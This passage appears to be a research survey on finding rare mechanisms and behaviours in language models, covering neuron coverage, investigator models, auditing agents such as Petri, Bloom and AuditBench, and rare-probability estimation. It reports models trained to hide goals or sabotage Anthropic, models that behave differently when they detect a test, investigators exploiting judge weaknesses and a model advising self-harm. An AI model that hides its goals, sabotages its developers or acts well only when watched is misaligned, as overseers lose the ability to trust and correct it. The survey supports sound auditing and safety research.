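They warn against maximizing coverage but don't conclude that it is useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs. This criticism applies to DeepXplore, which directly rewards disagreement between networks.

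The results are less relevant to finding rarely used mechanisms. An adversarial error may involve only common mechanisms, so a method that is poor at causing errors could still be good at activating unusual units. The added term also pulls neurons towards their layer's average, whereas a search for a rare mechanism is meant to make one unit fire strongly. The finding on naturalness is more worrying, because unnatural inputs may activate their targets through interference.

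### Coverage in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured coverage in language models. On classification tasks with a threshold of 0.25, 5,000 ordinary inputs already covered 96.6% of the units in Meta's Llama-2 and all of those in BERT, so a search could add almost nothing. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage fell to 37.1% for Llama-2 and 83.0% for BERT.

They then added texts with altered characters or words, some of which changed the model's answer. The texts that changed the answer increased coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones did. A stricter criterion counts a unit as covered only if it exceeds its highest value on the training data. In decoder-only models such as Llama-2, coverage by this criterion rose by 22.6 percentage points with the alterations that caused errors and by 21.8 with the harmless ones. Since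 even harmless alterations can push many units past their previous maximum, exceeding it is weak evidence that an input has activated a rarely used mechanism.

Ren and colleagues also average each unit's activations over all the tokens in a text. A unit that outputs 1 on one token in 128 and 0 on the others averages less than 0.01, so this measure would probably miss a mechanism that responds to a single word. When they used coverage to guide the construction of inputs, the number that caused errors rose by only 4.56% according to the paper's abstract, or 3.35% according to its introduction.

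A newer criterion measures how much the neurons in a layer vary together, but Ren and colleagues found that adding tests could lower the score. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews the paper that proposed this criterion.

Other recent work measures coverage along directions or latents. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, object that almost any change in meaning alters neuron activations, whether or not it matters for safety. They run a model on a small set of harmful prompts and find the main directions in which its activations vary. A test prompt covers a concept if the activations it produces extend far enough in the corresponding direction.

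*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoder latents to measure a dataset's coverage. Coverage is the share of the task-relevant latents active in a large reference dataset that a smaller dataset also activates. If the reference data activate 1,000 relevant latents and the smaller dataset activates 600 of them, coverage is 60%. A language model then writes texts from descriptions of the other 400 latents, and the method keeps only texts that activate them. Fine-tuning on 2,000 such texts gave results comparable to fine-tuning on an existing dataset of 300,000.

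Both measures are still circular. Wei and colleagues' harmful prompts determine which directions count, and Li and colleagues can count a latent as missed only if it already exists and is active in the reference data. A mechanism without a latent appears in neither the 600 nor the 1,000, so coverage could reach 100% with any number of mechanisms missing.

### Why covering neurons doesn't cover mechanisms

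Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with a picture of a clown, whose red nose activates a "red" neuron and a "nose" neuron together and might make a network mistake the face for a car. But neuron coverage can't show that the tests lack this picture. Once a red car has activated the "red" neuron and an ordinary face has activated the "nose" neuron, both count as covered, so adding the clown doesn't increase coverage.

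Counting combinations of neurons quickly becomes impractical. A layer with 3,072 neurons, as in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, has about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples. Most of these probably don't correspond to any mechanism.

Superposition makes the mismatch worse. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy construction in which layers of 21 neurons contain 64 circuits. Only one circuit is active at a time, and groups of eight share the same source or destination neurons. If the circuits connect each of eight sets of source neurons to each of eight sets of destination neurons, then eight inputs, each using a different source set and destination set, would cover 100% of the neurons that the circuits use but only 8 of the 64 circuits (12.5%).

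A neuron is worth investigating if no test has activated it, but even an activated neuron may have functions that the tests didn't exercise.

### Other substitute targets

Researchers can also search for unusual activations or for errors in the decomposition. *TensorFuzz* (2018), for example, applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. This method repeatedly alters inputs and uses a coverage measure to choose which ones to keep. In the table, a(x) is the list of activations on input x, and â(x) is a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

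| Target | Quantity to maximize | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron in turn | The neuron's value | Tried by Pei and colleagues |
| Random directions | r · a(x), for a random direction r | Tried by Thompson and colleagues, to compare constructed and natural text |
| Autoencoder error | ‖a(x) − â(x)‖² / ‖a(x)‖² | Proposal |
| Remainder component | KL divergence between the outputs with and without Δ | Proposal |
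| Disagreement between models | The difference between their outputs | Tried by Pei and colleagues |
| Novelty | The distance from a(x) to the nearest activations already found | Tried in related forms, including *TensorFuzz* |

Random directions are unlikely to isolate a mechanism. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a particular mechanism's direction is typically about 0.04, and the chance that it exceeds 0.5 is below one in 10⁴⁸. In a search along a random direction, combining many common features is usually easier than activating one rare mechanism.

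A high autoencoder error is more informative, since a feature without a latent causes error. But having too many familiar features in one input also causes error. An autoencoder that allows 100 active latents will poorly reconstruct a text that contains 300 features, even if each feature has a latent. Researchers could check whether the errors on several constructed inputs point in the same direction, which would suggest that the autoencoder is missing a single feature.

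Searching for inputs on which Δ matters would extend VPD's adversary from ablations to text. A better target would be the change in output from removing Δ and every subcomponent that the importance network marks as unimportant, because most of a rare mechanism's weights are probably in the subcomponents rather than in Δ. However, the importance network may wrongly mark a familiar subcomponent as unimportant on a strange input. Researchers could check for this by optimizing the importance values for that input directly, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they prune the model for a specific behaviour.

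These last two targets resemble DeepXplore's disagreement term, with the decomposition as the second model. Two independently trained networks would be less useful because they may both have the rare mechanism and disagree about many other things. Comparing a model before and after a later training stage is more promising if that stage produced the mechanism.

Novelty has the opposite problem, since gibberish can produce almost unlimited new activations. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a related measure, "surprise adequacy", which estimates how unlikely an input is given the training data. Such a measure would flag the Welsh recipe, but also random characters. Searching for new behaviour instead of new activations avoids some of this noise.

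Any target based on the model's output also gives the search little guidance. The three-condition unit outputs zero until a text meets all three conditions. Until then, the network therefore agrees with a decomposition that lacks the unit, and the unit provides no gradient for the search to follow.

A sensible compromise would be to search from several starting points for inputs that activate each neuron before its nonlinearity, then keep the inputs on which the network and its decomposition disagree. The four-layer model has 12,288 feed-forward neurons. Cardoso and colleagues reported 80 seconds per search for a larger model, and at that rate one search per neuron would take about 11 days on one GPU. The searches could still miss a rare mechanism that shares its neurons with common ones, because each search may find only the common uses.

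### Adding constructed inputs to the data

The fifth premise is that adding the inputs to the data yields a decomposition that contains the mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey provide the most relevant evidence, although they chose their target inputs instead of constructing them. In their toy network, a full decomposition of the first matrix finds 100 mechanisms, one for each input feature. When they targeted three features, their method recovered exactly the three corresponding mechanisms and converged in about 500 steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition.

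This is good evidence that a decomposition can isolate mechanisms from suitable examples. But each of these target features had its own mechanism, whereas a constructed input may activate many unrelated features along with its target.

Evidence from retraining is mixed, and it is less direct because retraining changes what a network does, while a decomposition should only describe it. Pei and colleagues got up to 3% higher accuracy by retraining on their constructed inputs than by retraining on the same number of random or adversarial ones. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which retraining on coverage-guided inputs raised coverage without improving the models' quality to match.

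Constructed inputs need more weight than their natural frequency would give them, because otherwise rare mechanisms would again barely affect the loss. If one of the 64 passages in every VPD batch were constructed, and these passages rotated among 1,000 different mechanisms, each mechanism would appear in 400 batches over 400,000 steps. A mechanism that occurs naturally once in a billion positions would otherwise appear in about 13.

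Even then, a mechanism needed at one position in each of its passages would have a mean importance of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. That is below the usual threshold of one millionth, so the mechanism would count as dead, and researchers would have to measure importance separately on the constructed passages. Giving those passages a larger share of the batch would provide more training signal, but more of the decomposition's parts would then go to odd text.

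Targeted decomposition could limit this distortion. Researchers could use the constructed inputs as the target stream and ordinary text as the other stream. They could then compare the result with an existing full decomposition and look for parts that the full decomposition lacks.

### Telling a mechanism from an artefact

A search can introduce correlations between features in the inputs it constructs. Suppose every constructed input contains a rare feature and the same common feature, each at strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder can represent them with two latents at a total activation of 2, or with one combined latent at an activation of about 1.41. A penalty on total activation favours the combined latent, whose cosine similarity with the rare feature is only 0.71. Independent searches would help, because the rare feature would then appear alongside different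 features.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's checks on the two Python prompts suggest other tests. Two decompositions with different random seeds gave very similar input directions. Of the 77 subcomponents from the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one single-prompt decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they also swapped the output directions of subcomponents specific to each prompt. The edited model completed the numpy import with "pd" and the pandas import with "np", although the training objective did not require subcomponents that allow this.

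Agreement between decomposition runs with different seeds is weaker evidence when the inputs are constructed, because both runs learn from whatever pattern the search produced. Researchers should therefore repeat the search as well as the decomposition. They should also test whether the new part explains inputs from searches not used in training, and whether removing it affects the model's behavior on any natural text that activates the target.

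### A toy experiment

The toy network with 100 known mechanisms would allow a direct test of the fifth premise:

1. Apply a fixed random rotation to the network's inputs, so that no single input number corresponds to one feature, and train the network on all 100 features.
2. Decompose the network using data that leave out ten of the features.
3. Search for inputs that maximize a substitute target, without using any information about the missing features.
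4. Add these inputs to the data and decompose the network again.
5. Compare the weights of each of the ten mechanisms with those of the most similar component, using cosine similarity.

Several versions of step 4 would help to separate the possible explanations.

| Data added | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| None | How much the decomposition recovers without help |
| Natural examples of the ten features | The best result to expect from better data |
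| Constructed inputs | The effect of the search |
| The same number of random inputs | Whether any unfamiliar input would work as well |
| Constructed inputs for a network trained without the ten features | How many false mechanisms the procedure produces |

The premise would gain support if constructed inputs did nearly as well as natural examples and much better than random inputs, and if the network without the ten features yielded few new components. If natural examples worked but constructed ones didn't, the problem would be the search or the unrelated features in the inputs it constructs.

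A simpler version using sparse autoencoders could test the mixing without the search. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generates artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, which appear at frequencies from about one in 16 samples to one in 316,000. It scores an autoencoder by how closely its latents match those directions. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a smaller set-up, with 100 directions in 50 dimensions and five active in each sample. Researchers could remove ten directions from the ordinary samples and add them back in a few artificial ones, each alongside four other directions. They could then compare recovery when those four stay the same in every added sample with recovery when they vary, to measure how much an unvaried search harms it.

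## Investigator models and auditing agents

If researchers can describe a behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, they can search for prompts that make a language model show it without knowing which latent or neuron to activate. This search is called behaviour elicitation, and language models now do much of it. An investigator model learns to write prompts that make another model, the target, show a stated behaviour. An auditing agent, which is a language model with tools, also decides which behaviours to look for.

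A behaviour is a less specific target than a mechanism, because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a prompt could get a model to output a particular sentence about red pandas by including the sentence and asking the model to repeat it, or by supplying the opening of an encyclopedia article on the animal. The first prompt probably relies on copying and the second on recalled facts. A mechanism can also act without visibly changing the model's behaviour. A model might detect that a conversation is a test, for instance, and give the same answer it would have given otherwise.

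### Learning to guess the prompt

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, treat elicitation as inference about a missing prompt. Given a response y, they want to sample prompts x from the posterior distribution

p(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x).

The prior, p(x), is the probability of the prompt under a language model. The likelihood, p(y|x), is the probability that the target produces y after that prompt. Nguyen and colleagues' rule for sampling images has the same form. Suppose a fluent prompt has a log prior of −40 and a log likelihood of −2, while a gibberish prompt has −90 and −0.1. The gibberish is more likely to produce the response, but the two logs sum to −42 for the fluent prompt and −90.1 for the gibberish, so the fluent prompt has a much higher posterior probability.

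GCG and similar methods run a new search for every target response. Li and colleagues instead train one investigator model on many responses, and it can then quickly propose prompts for new ones. In most experiments, the target model and the investigator's starting model were both versions of Llama-3.1 8B.

Li and colleagues first trained the investigator as a reverse model, which predicts the prompt from the response. Running the target on a prompt is easier than inferring the prompt from a response, so they used the target to generate the training data. In their first experiment, they recorded how the target continued a million passages from FineWeb, a large web corpus, then fine-tuned the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation. The investigator's prompts were usually on the right subject but didn't reliably produce the desired response.

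The next stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of reinforcement learning that trains on pairs of outputs. The investigator writes several prompts for the same response, and the better prompt in each pair is the one that gives that response a higher probability under the target model. Training then makes the investigator more likely to write the better prompt. This improved the prompts, but some runs collapsed into the single strategy of including the desired response in the prompt and asking the target to repeat it.

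To find other strategies, Li and colleagues trained further investigators, each with a penalty on prompts that earlier ones were likely to write. The new reward is

r(x) = log p(y|x) − λ log p_prev(x|y),

where p_prev is the average of the previous investigators' distributions and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, two prompts might score as follows, leaving fluency aside.

| Prompt | log p(y\|x) | log p_prev(x\|y) | Reward |
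|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the target to repeat the response | −0.1 | −4 | 1.9 |
| Leads naturally into the response | −1.5 | −20 | 8.5 |

The repetition prompt is better at producing the response, but the second prompt gets the higher reward because the earlier investigators would rarely have written it.

This is a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method that optimizes a complicated function by repeatedly optimizing a simpler approximation and moving part of the way towards the result. The function here is

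E[log p(y|x)] + β₁H − β₂C,

where E is the average over the investigator's prompts, H is their entropy, which measures diversity, and C is their cross-entropy under a language model. The penalty λ equals β₁ − β₂. If both weights are 1, the best possible investigator samples exactly from the posterior.

The first experiment used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1, which changes the ideal distribution to one proportional to

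p(y|x)^(1/0.6) p(x)^(0.1/0.6).

The prior therefore has much less influence than in the true posterior. If one prompt is a billion times less probable than another but equally effective, it is a billion times rarer in the posterior but only about 32 times rarer in this distribution. This should help the investigator find rare triggers, but it still has to generate such a prompt during training before it can learn from it.

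Li and colleagues tested the investigators on 4,096 continuations of web passages, without showing them the original passages. The scores below are log probabilities of the desired continuation, so values closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average score | Score of the best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse model | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
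| Four rounds of Frank-Wolfe combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO gave the best average, but the combined investigators found better prompts when given several attempts. For a passage that began with a red panda's length and weight, the DPO investigator put most of the passage in its prompt. A later investigator wrote a list of facts about the animal that broke off partway through stating its length. Another wrote the start of a news report about a scientific study.

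This variety matters for the fourth premise, that constructed inputs activate mechanisms in the same way natural inputs would. A model asked to repeat text can produce almost any response, so getting a response this way tells us little about when the model would give it without being asked to repeat it. The later prompts are more likely to make the model use the knowledge behind the passage. However, Li and colleagues didn't examine the target's internals, so it is still a guess that the strategies use different mechanisms.

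### Eliciting behaviours described in words

Most behaviours can appear in more than one response, so Li and colleagues describe the behaviour in a rubric that pairs a question about the response with the answer they want. A language model acting as a verifier estimates the probability of that answer.

The search has two steps. One model writes responses that satisfy the rubric, and the investigator then looks for prompts that produce those responses. In an early test, an investigator trained directly on the verifier's score did no better than the reverse model, and both averaged −1.13 on a log scale. The two-step method averaged −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 for the original prompts from which the rubrics came.

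The main tests covered hallucinations and "aberrant behaviors". The 3,600 rubrics for hallucinations came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often get false answers. The 3,804 rubrics for aberrant behaviors came from descriptions of symptoms in the DSM-5, a manual of mental disorders. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of 25 prompts elicited the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Reverse model | After DPO | Three rounds combined |
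|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Aberrant behaviours | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

Most of the success came from the reverse model, and later training added only a few percentage points. The rates count a set of 25 prompts as a success if at least one works, so individual prompts could be far less reliable. If every rubric were equally difficult, an 85% success rate would require only about 7% of the prompts to work. Taking 25 prompts from each of the three rounds raised the rate for hallucinations to 93%. The rate would have been above 99% with 75 independent prompts and equally difficult rubrics, so some misconceptions must be much harder to elicit than others.

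The examples vary in how convincing they are. One rubric specified the misconception that red angers bulls. The investigator generated a question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and the target's answer was that the cape's colour and movement stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. The question was ordinary, and the answer contained a real factual error. Another rubric specified the claim that a vampire's bite turns a person into a vampire. The investigator generated a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the target continued it in the same spirit. This looks more like the continuation of a story than a false belief.

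Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct was both target and verifier, so it could have approved errors that it was prone to make. Li and colleagues report that investigators sometimes exploited weaknesses in language-model judges, and they call for more reliable verification. The high success rates also suggest that many of these behaviours weren't especially rare. The experiment is good evidence that investigators can handle many kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't measure how well they find behaviours that ordinary prompts almost never elicit.

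### Rewarding a behaviour before it appears

Reinforcement learning works poorly when the behaviour is so rare that the investigator almost never gets a reward. *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), from the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, addresses this problem with the propensity bound (PRBO). According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, this is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a written criterion.

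Suppose s(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how well response y meets the criterion. The target's propensity on prompt x is then

P(x) = Σ p(y|x)s(y),

where the sum covers all possible responses. If every matching response scores 1, P(x) is simply the probability of the behaviour.

Suppose one prompt elicits the behaviour with a probability of four in a million and another with a probability of forty in a million. The second prompt is ten times better, but the chance that 1,000 sampled responses contain no example of the behaviour is 99.6% for the first prompt and 96% for the second. An investigator that learned from these samples would usually get zero reward for both prompts, so it couldn't tell which was better.

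Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, explains that the solution is to sample from a separate proposal model, which provides a smoother reward. If the proposal model writes response y with probability q(y|x), importance sampling (weighting each response to correct for the different sampling probabilities) gives

P(x) = E_q[p(y|x)s(y)/q(y|x)],

provided that q can produce every response that contributes to P(x). The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

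log P(x) ≥ E_q[log p(y|x) + log s(y) − log q(y|x)].

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, which is how Chowdhury, one of the report's authors, described the propensity bound on X.

For example, suppose only two responses, A and B, show the behaviour, both with a score of 1. The target produces A with probability one in a million and B with probability three in a million, so the true propensity is four in a million. A proposal model that always writes A gives a lower bound of one in a million. One that writes A and B equally often gives a bound of about 3.46 in a million, and one that writes B three times as often as A gives a bound of exactly four in a million.

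The investigator can now learn from a change that direct sampling would usually miss. If a new prompt makes A and B each ten times more likely, the bound also rises tenfold, even if the target never produces either response during training. Training requires only the probabilities that the target assigns to these responses. This is practical for open-weight models, since anyone with enough hardware can compute the probability they assign to a response that another model wrote.

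A high bound guarantees a high propensity if the judge is accurate and the average over q is estimated precisely. A low bound is much less informative, because the proposal model may have missed the responses that the target would give. In this respect, it resembles a failed search for text that activates a latent.

The bound also doesn't measure realism. It depends on the probability of a response after a given prompt, so maximizing it alone could again produce requests for the target to repeat the response. Penalizing cross-entropy would discourage gibberish, but these requests can be fluent. The investigator needs a separate reward for prompts that a user might plausibly write, and the weight on that reward sets the tradeoff between propensity and realism.

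According to a summary by 3Blue1Brown, Transluce trained investigator models to write realistic prompts for models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The investigator models found previously unknown concerning behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In an example from Schwettmann, a prompt imitated an anxious and depressed user, and Qwen advised the user to injure themselves as a reminder that they were alive.

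These examples suggest that a constructed input can expose rare and harmful behaviour without looking strange. They don't show that the model has a special mechanism for encouraging self-harm, because it may have combined common mechanisms for offering advice, matching a user's tone and inventing symbolic gestures. Schwettmann describes preliminary work that varies features of the prompts one at a time to see how each affects the response. This could identify which features matter, but identifying the parts of the model responsible would require interventions inside it.

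Schwettmann also notes that finding these situations doesn't reveal how likely they are in the real world. A prompt might elicit harmful advice in a tenth of responses even though users almost never send it. Investigators can raise the propensity on their own prompts without changing its average over users' prompts.

### Agents that choose their own hypotheses

An investigator trained on a rubric can search only for behaviours that somebody has thought to describe. Auditing agents are meant to remove that limit. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Marks, Bricken and colleagues introduced three such agents and tested them on models in which Anthropic researchers had planted problems.

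The first agent carries out open-ended investigations. It can chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Its main test was to find the hidden goal of a model trained to keep that goal secret, a task Anthropic had previously given to human research teams. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools and found signs that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it.

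The agent solved the task in 13% of runs under conditions that Marks and colleagues considered realistic. It often fixed on an early hypothesis and failed to consider others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine the findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Repeated attempts alone could explain that increase. If each run independently succeeded 13% of the time, at least one of four runs would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. To benefit from those successes, the outer agent would have to recognize the right answer among several wrong ones. Pooling helps less if the agents tend to make the same early mistake.

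Investigations could run for hundreds of turns. Anthropic published a summary of one run in which the agent began with simple conversations, catalogued the target's behaviours from turn 21 to turn 100, and searched the training data around turn 126. It was still testing alternative hypotheses after turn 500 and finished with a sweep across subjects that lasted until turn 780. Marks and colleagues say their agents sometimes struggled to keep track of what they had learned over a long investigation, which is less of a problem for people.

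Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to the agent's success on the hidden-goal task, because they gave it clues it might not have found through conversation alone. Marks and colleagues had used this task while developing the agent, so its success rate could be lower on an unfamiliar model, even though they took measures against overfitting.

The second agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds an evaluation to measure it. In 88% of runs, the evaluation distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

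Simple sampling explains part of the difficulty with rare behaviours. If the planted behaviour appears on one in 200 relevant prompts, an evaluation with 50 prompts would contain no example of it 78% of the time, in which case both models would score zero. More prompts would help, but finding the conditions that make the behaviour common would be more efficient. Subtle behaviours are a different problem, because a judge may overlook them even when they appear in most responses.

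The third agent conducts hundreds of conversations in parallel without being told which behaviour to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 35% to 93%. It also produces many potentially worrying transcripts that a person has to review. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4 before release, and it found behaviours nobody had planted, including the "spiritual bliss" attractor state described in the Claude 4 system card.

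That result is useful because planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Planting a behaviour does give researchers a known answer to measure success against. An audit of an ordinary model can show that an agent finds real problems, but not how many it misses.

### Petri, Bloom and AuditBench

Later tools made this kind of testing easier to repeat. Petri, released in October 2025, is an open-source framework in which AI agents create test environments for other models, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. A second version followed in January 2026, with 70 more starting scenarios, results for newer models and changes intended to make the tests harder for models to recognize.

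Bloom, released in December 2025, generates an evaluation for one chosen behaviour. Anthropic used it to compare 16 frontier models on four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, long-term sabotage under instruction, self-preservation, and bias in a model's own favour. Designing and generating the four evaluations took only a few days. Bloom reports an elicitation rate, the share of conversations in which a judge scores the behaviour's presence at 7 or more out of 10.

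The elicitation rate depends on the scenarios as well as the model, so it isn't an estimate of how often users will encounter the behaviour. It is most useful for comparing models on similar scenarios. The cutoff can also hide differences. For example, a model that scores 6 in every conversation has a rate of zero, while one that scores 7 in a tenth of them and 1 in the rest has a rate of 10%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests the auditors themselves. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models do not disclose the behaviour when asked directly. The benchmark uses several training methods to plant the behaviours and prevent disclosure. The success of audits varied with the method, so the description of a behaviour is not enough to predict how hard it will be to find.

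AuditBench also tests the same agent with different sets of tools. Some tools that revealed useful evidence on their own did little to improve the agent's audits, a difference the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap. The agent did best with tools that needed only the target's text output and used other language models to help generate prompts. Interpretability tools were important on the hidden-goal task, but the two results may not conflict. That task involved one model, whereas AuditBench covers many behaviours, and an agent can fail to use the right clue even when a tool exposes it.

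*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested the audits that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign models. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour. Even for overt saboteurs, three successes leave a lot of uncertainty about the detection rate, because a method that catches only 37% of them would catch all three about one time in 20.

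These results support using agents to audit models for behaviours that appear reasonably often or leave clues elsewhere. They give weaker support for using agents to find behaviours with rare triggers, because an agent needs a reason to suspect a trigger before it can test many variations of it.

### The limits of plausible prompts

A language model's ability to predict what people might write helps in finding realistic prompts, but it also limits the search. Li and colleagues' reverse model learns from prompts in an ordinary dataset. A million independent prompts would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one that meets a one-in-a-billion condition. As in a similar problem with decompositions, the reverse model's training data therefore rarely contain the inputs it is supposed to find.

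It can sometimes overcome this because the response provides clues about the prompt. Suppose the unit for Welsh recipes that mention chess causes a model to name dishes after chess openings. Someone who saw only the response could guess much of the prompt, and so could a reverse model that had learned about each subject separately. But if the unit made the model switch to French, the response would contain no clue about Welsh, recipes or chess, so the trigger would be very hard to guess even though the behaviour would be easy to recognize.

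Reinforcement learning helps only if some of the investigator's prompts come closer than others to producing the behaviour. The propensity bound can detect small differences in probability, but the three-condition unit produces no difference until all three conditions hold. A planted trigger made of random characters is even harder to find, because a language model is very unlikely to write the right string by chance.

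In ContextBench, GPT-4o also beat gradient-based search when it knew the desired word, but not when it had only an imperfect description of a latent. A search for rare behaviour could combine the two methods, using a language model to propose whole scenarios and gradient-based token swaps to test odd variations of them.

An auditor may also share blind spots with its target. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment on activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Researchers built one oracle from a model with a preference for Italian food and another from a model fixated on submarines in military contexts. They gave the oracles activations from models with each behaviour, recorded on prompts that mentioned neither subject. Each oracle missed the behaviour of the model it was built from but detected the other.

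One possible explanation is that an oracle treats its own unusual tendency as normal and so doesn't report it. The experiment doesn't show that investigators have the same weakness, because it used only two behaviours and its oracles read activations instead of writing prompts. But it is a good reason to audit a model with agents built from several models, particularly when the usual auditor and the target were trained on similar data.

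Searching for categories of prompts could also make an investigator less dependent on individual guesses. Anthropic's "abstractive red-teaming", from March 2026, looks for categories of user queries that reliably lead a model to violate its intended character. A category such as "requests in Welsh for recipes based on board games" covers many wordings. If most prompts in the category elicit the behaviour, the finding is less likely to depend on one accidental phrase. A category is also easier to look for in records of real use, although the search still has to find the category first.

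### Whether the target notices the test

A prompt that contains the trigger for a behaviour may still fail to elicit it if the target model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(t − e), where t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and e is 1 when the conversation looks like an evaluation and 0 otherwise. In ordinary use, e is 0, so the trigger makes the unit output 1. If all of an auditor's conversations look like evaluations, e is always 1 and the unit outputs 0 even when the auditor has found the right trigger.

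This is similar to the fooling circuit that Geirhos and colleagues built, in which a small classifier made a unit respond differently to photographs and constructed images. Without anyone deliberately building such a classifier, a language model may learn during training that certain names, formats or improbable emergencies usually appear in tests, and its behaviour can then depend on them.

Boyer (2025), in a reading-group presentation on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, notes that the evaluation agent's prompts were often unrealistic and that the target recognized it was being evaluated in more than 1% of cases. If researchers judged this from what the target wrote, the true rate could be higher, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The fact that a target rarely mentions being tested is therefore weak evidence that the test didn't affect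 its behaviour.

Artificial prompts can also make harmful behaviour look more common than it is. A model that treats an absurd emergency as fiction may do something it wouldn't do in a believable one. Making the test more realistic could then lower the elicitation rate, but it would raise the rate for a model that behaves well only during tests. Because the error can go in either direction, researchers need to compare the same behaviour across realistic and unrealistic versions of a scenario.

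The changes in the second version of Petri were meant to reduce this problem. In March 2026, Anthropic also introduced a "realism win rate", which measures how easily a judge can distinguish Petri's transcripts from real deployment interactions. Anthropic used it to study the effect of giving the auditor real deployment resources for coding tasks. If a judge sees one transcript of each kind and has to choose the real one, accuracy near 50% means it can't tell them apart. The target might still detect differences that the judge misses.

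Researchers could check this more directly by comparing the target's activations on audit transcripts with those on similar real conversations, looking for parts of the target that respond only to the audits. If removing those parts changed the target's behaviour during an audit but not in ordinary use, that would be good evidence that recognition of the test had affected the result.

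## Estimating how often a rare behaviour would occur

A constructed prompt shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in use. That depends on the combined probability of all the inputs that produce it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, treat this as a problem of its own, low probability estimation. Given an input distribution D, a model M and a yes-or-no test C of the model's output, the task is to estimate

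Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D,

when the probability is too small to measure by sampling. A million random inputs will almost certainly contain no example of a behaviour with probability 10⁻¹⁰, or of one with probability 10⁻²⁰, so sampling can't tell the two apart. The same definition would work for a mechanism if C tested whether a unit's activation exceeded a threshold.

### Importance sampling

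Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that produces the behaviour more often, and then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of input x under D, then

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) × C(M(x))],

where E_q is the average over inputs drawn from q. The propensity bound applies the same identity to a model's responses instead of its inputs.

Suppose a group of inputs, A, produces the behaviour and has a natural probability of 10⁻⁶. A search distribution draws from A half the time and keeps the inputs within A in their natural proportions. Each hit then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. About 500 of 1,000 draws will be hits, which gives an estimate of 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion draws to be as precise.

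Suppose another group, B, also produces the behaviour and has a natural probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶, but the search never draws from it. The true probability is 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is ten times too low. The standard error is still about 3%, and the mistake can't be detected from the sample.

The formula is valid only if q gives some probability to every input that produces the behaviour, and the estimate is unreliable in practice if that probability is tiny. If q draws from B once in a billion times, the estimate is still correct on average, but only about one in a million runs of 1,000 draws would include an input from B. That input would have a weight of 9,000 and raise the estimate to about 9, which is impossible for a probability. Taking half the draws from D itself would keep every weight at 2 or less, but 1,000 draws would still miss B more than 99% of the time.

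A search's success rate gives little information about the inputs it doesn't visit. Thousands of prompts that activate a mechanism in the same way may all come from one set of inputs, and an estimate based on them is usually too low. Using a different search to find a second set would improve the estimate far more than drawing more prompts from the first.

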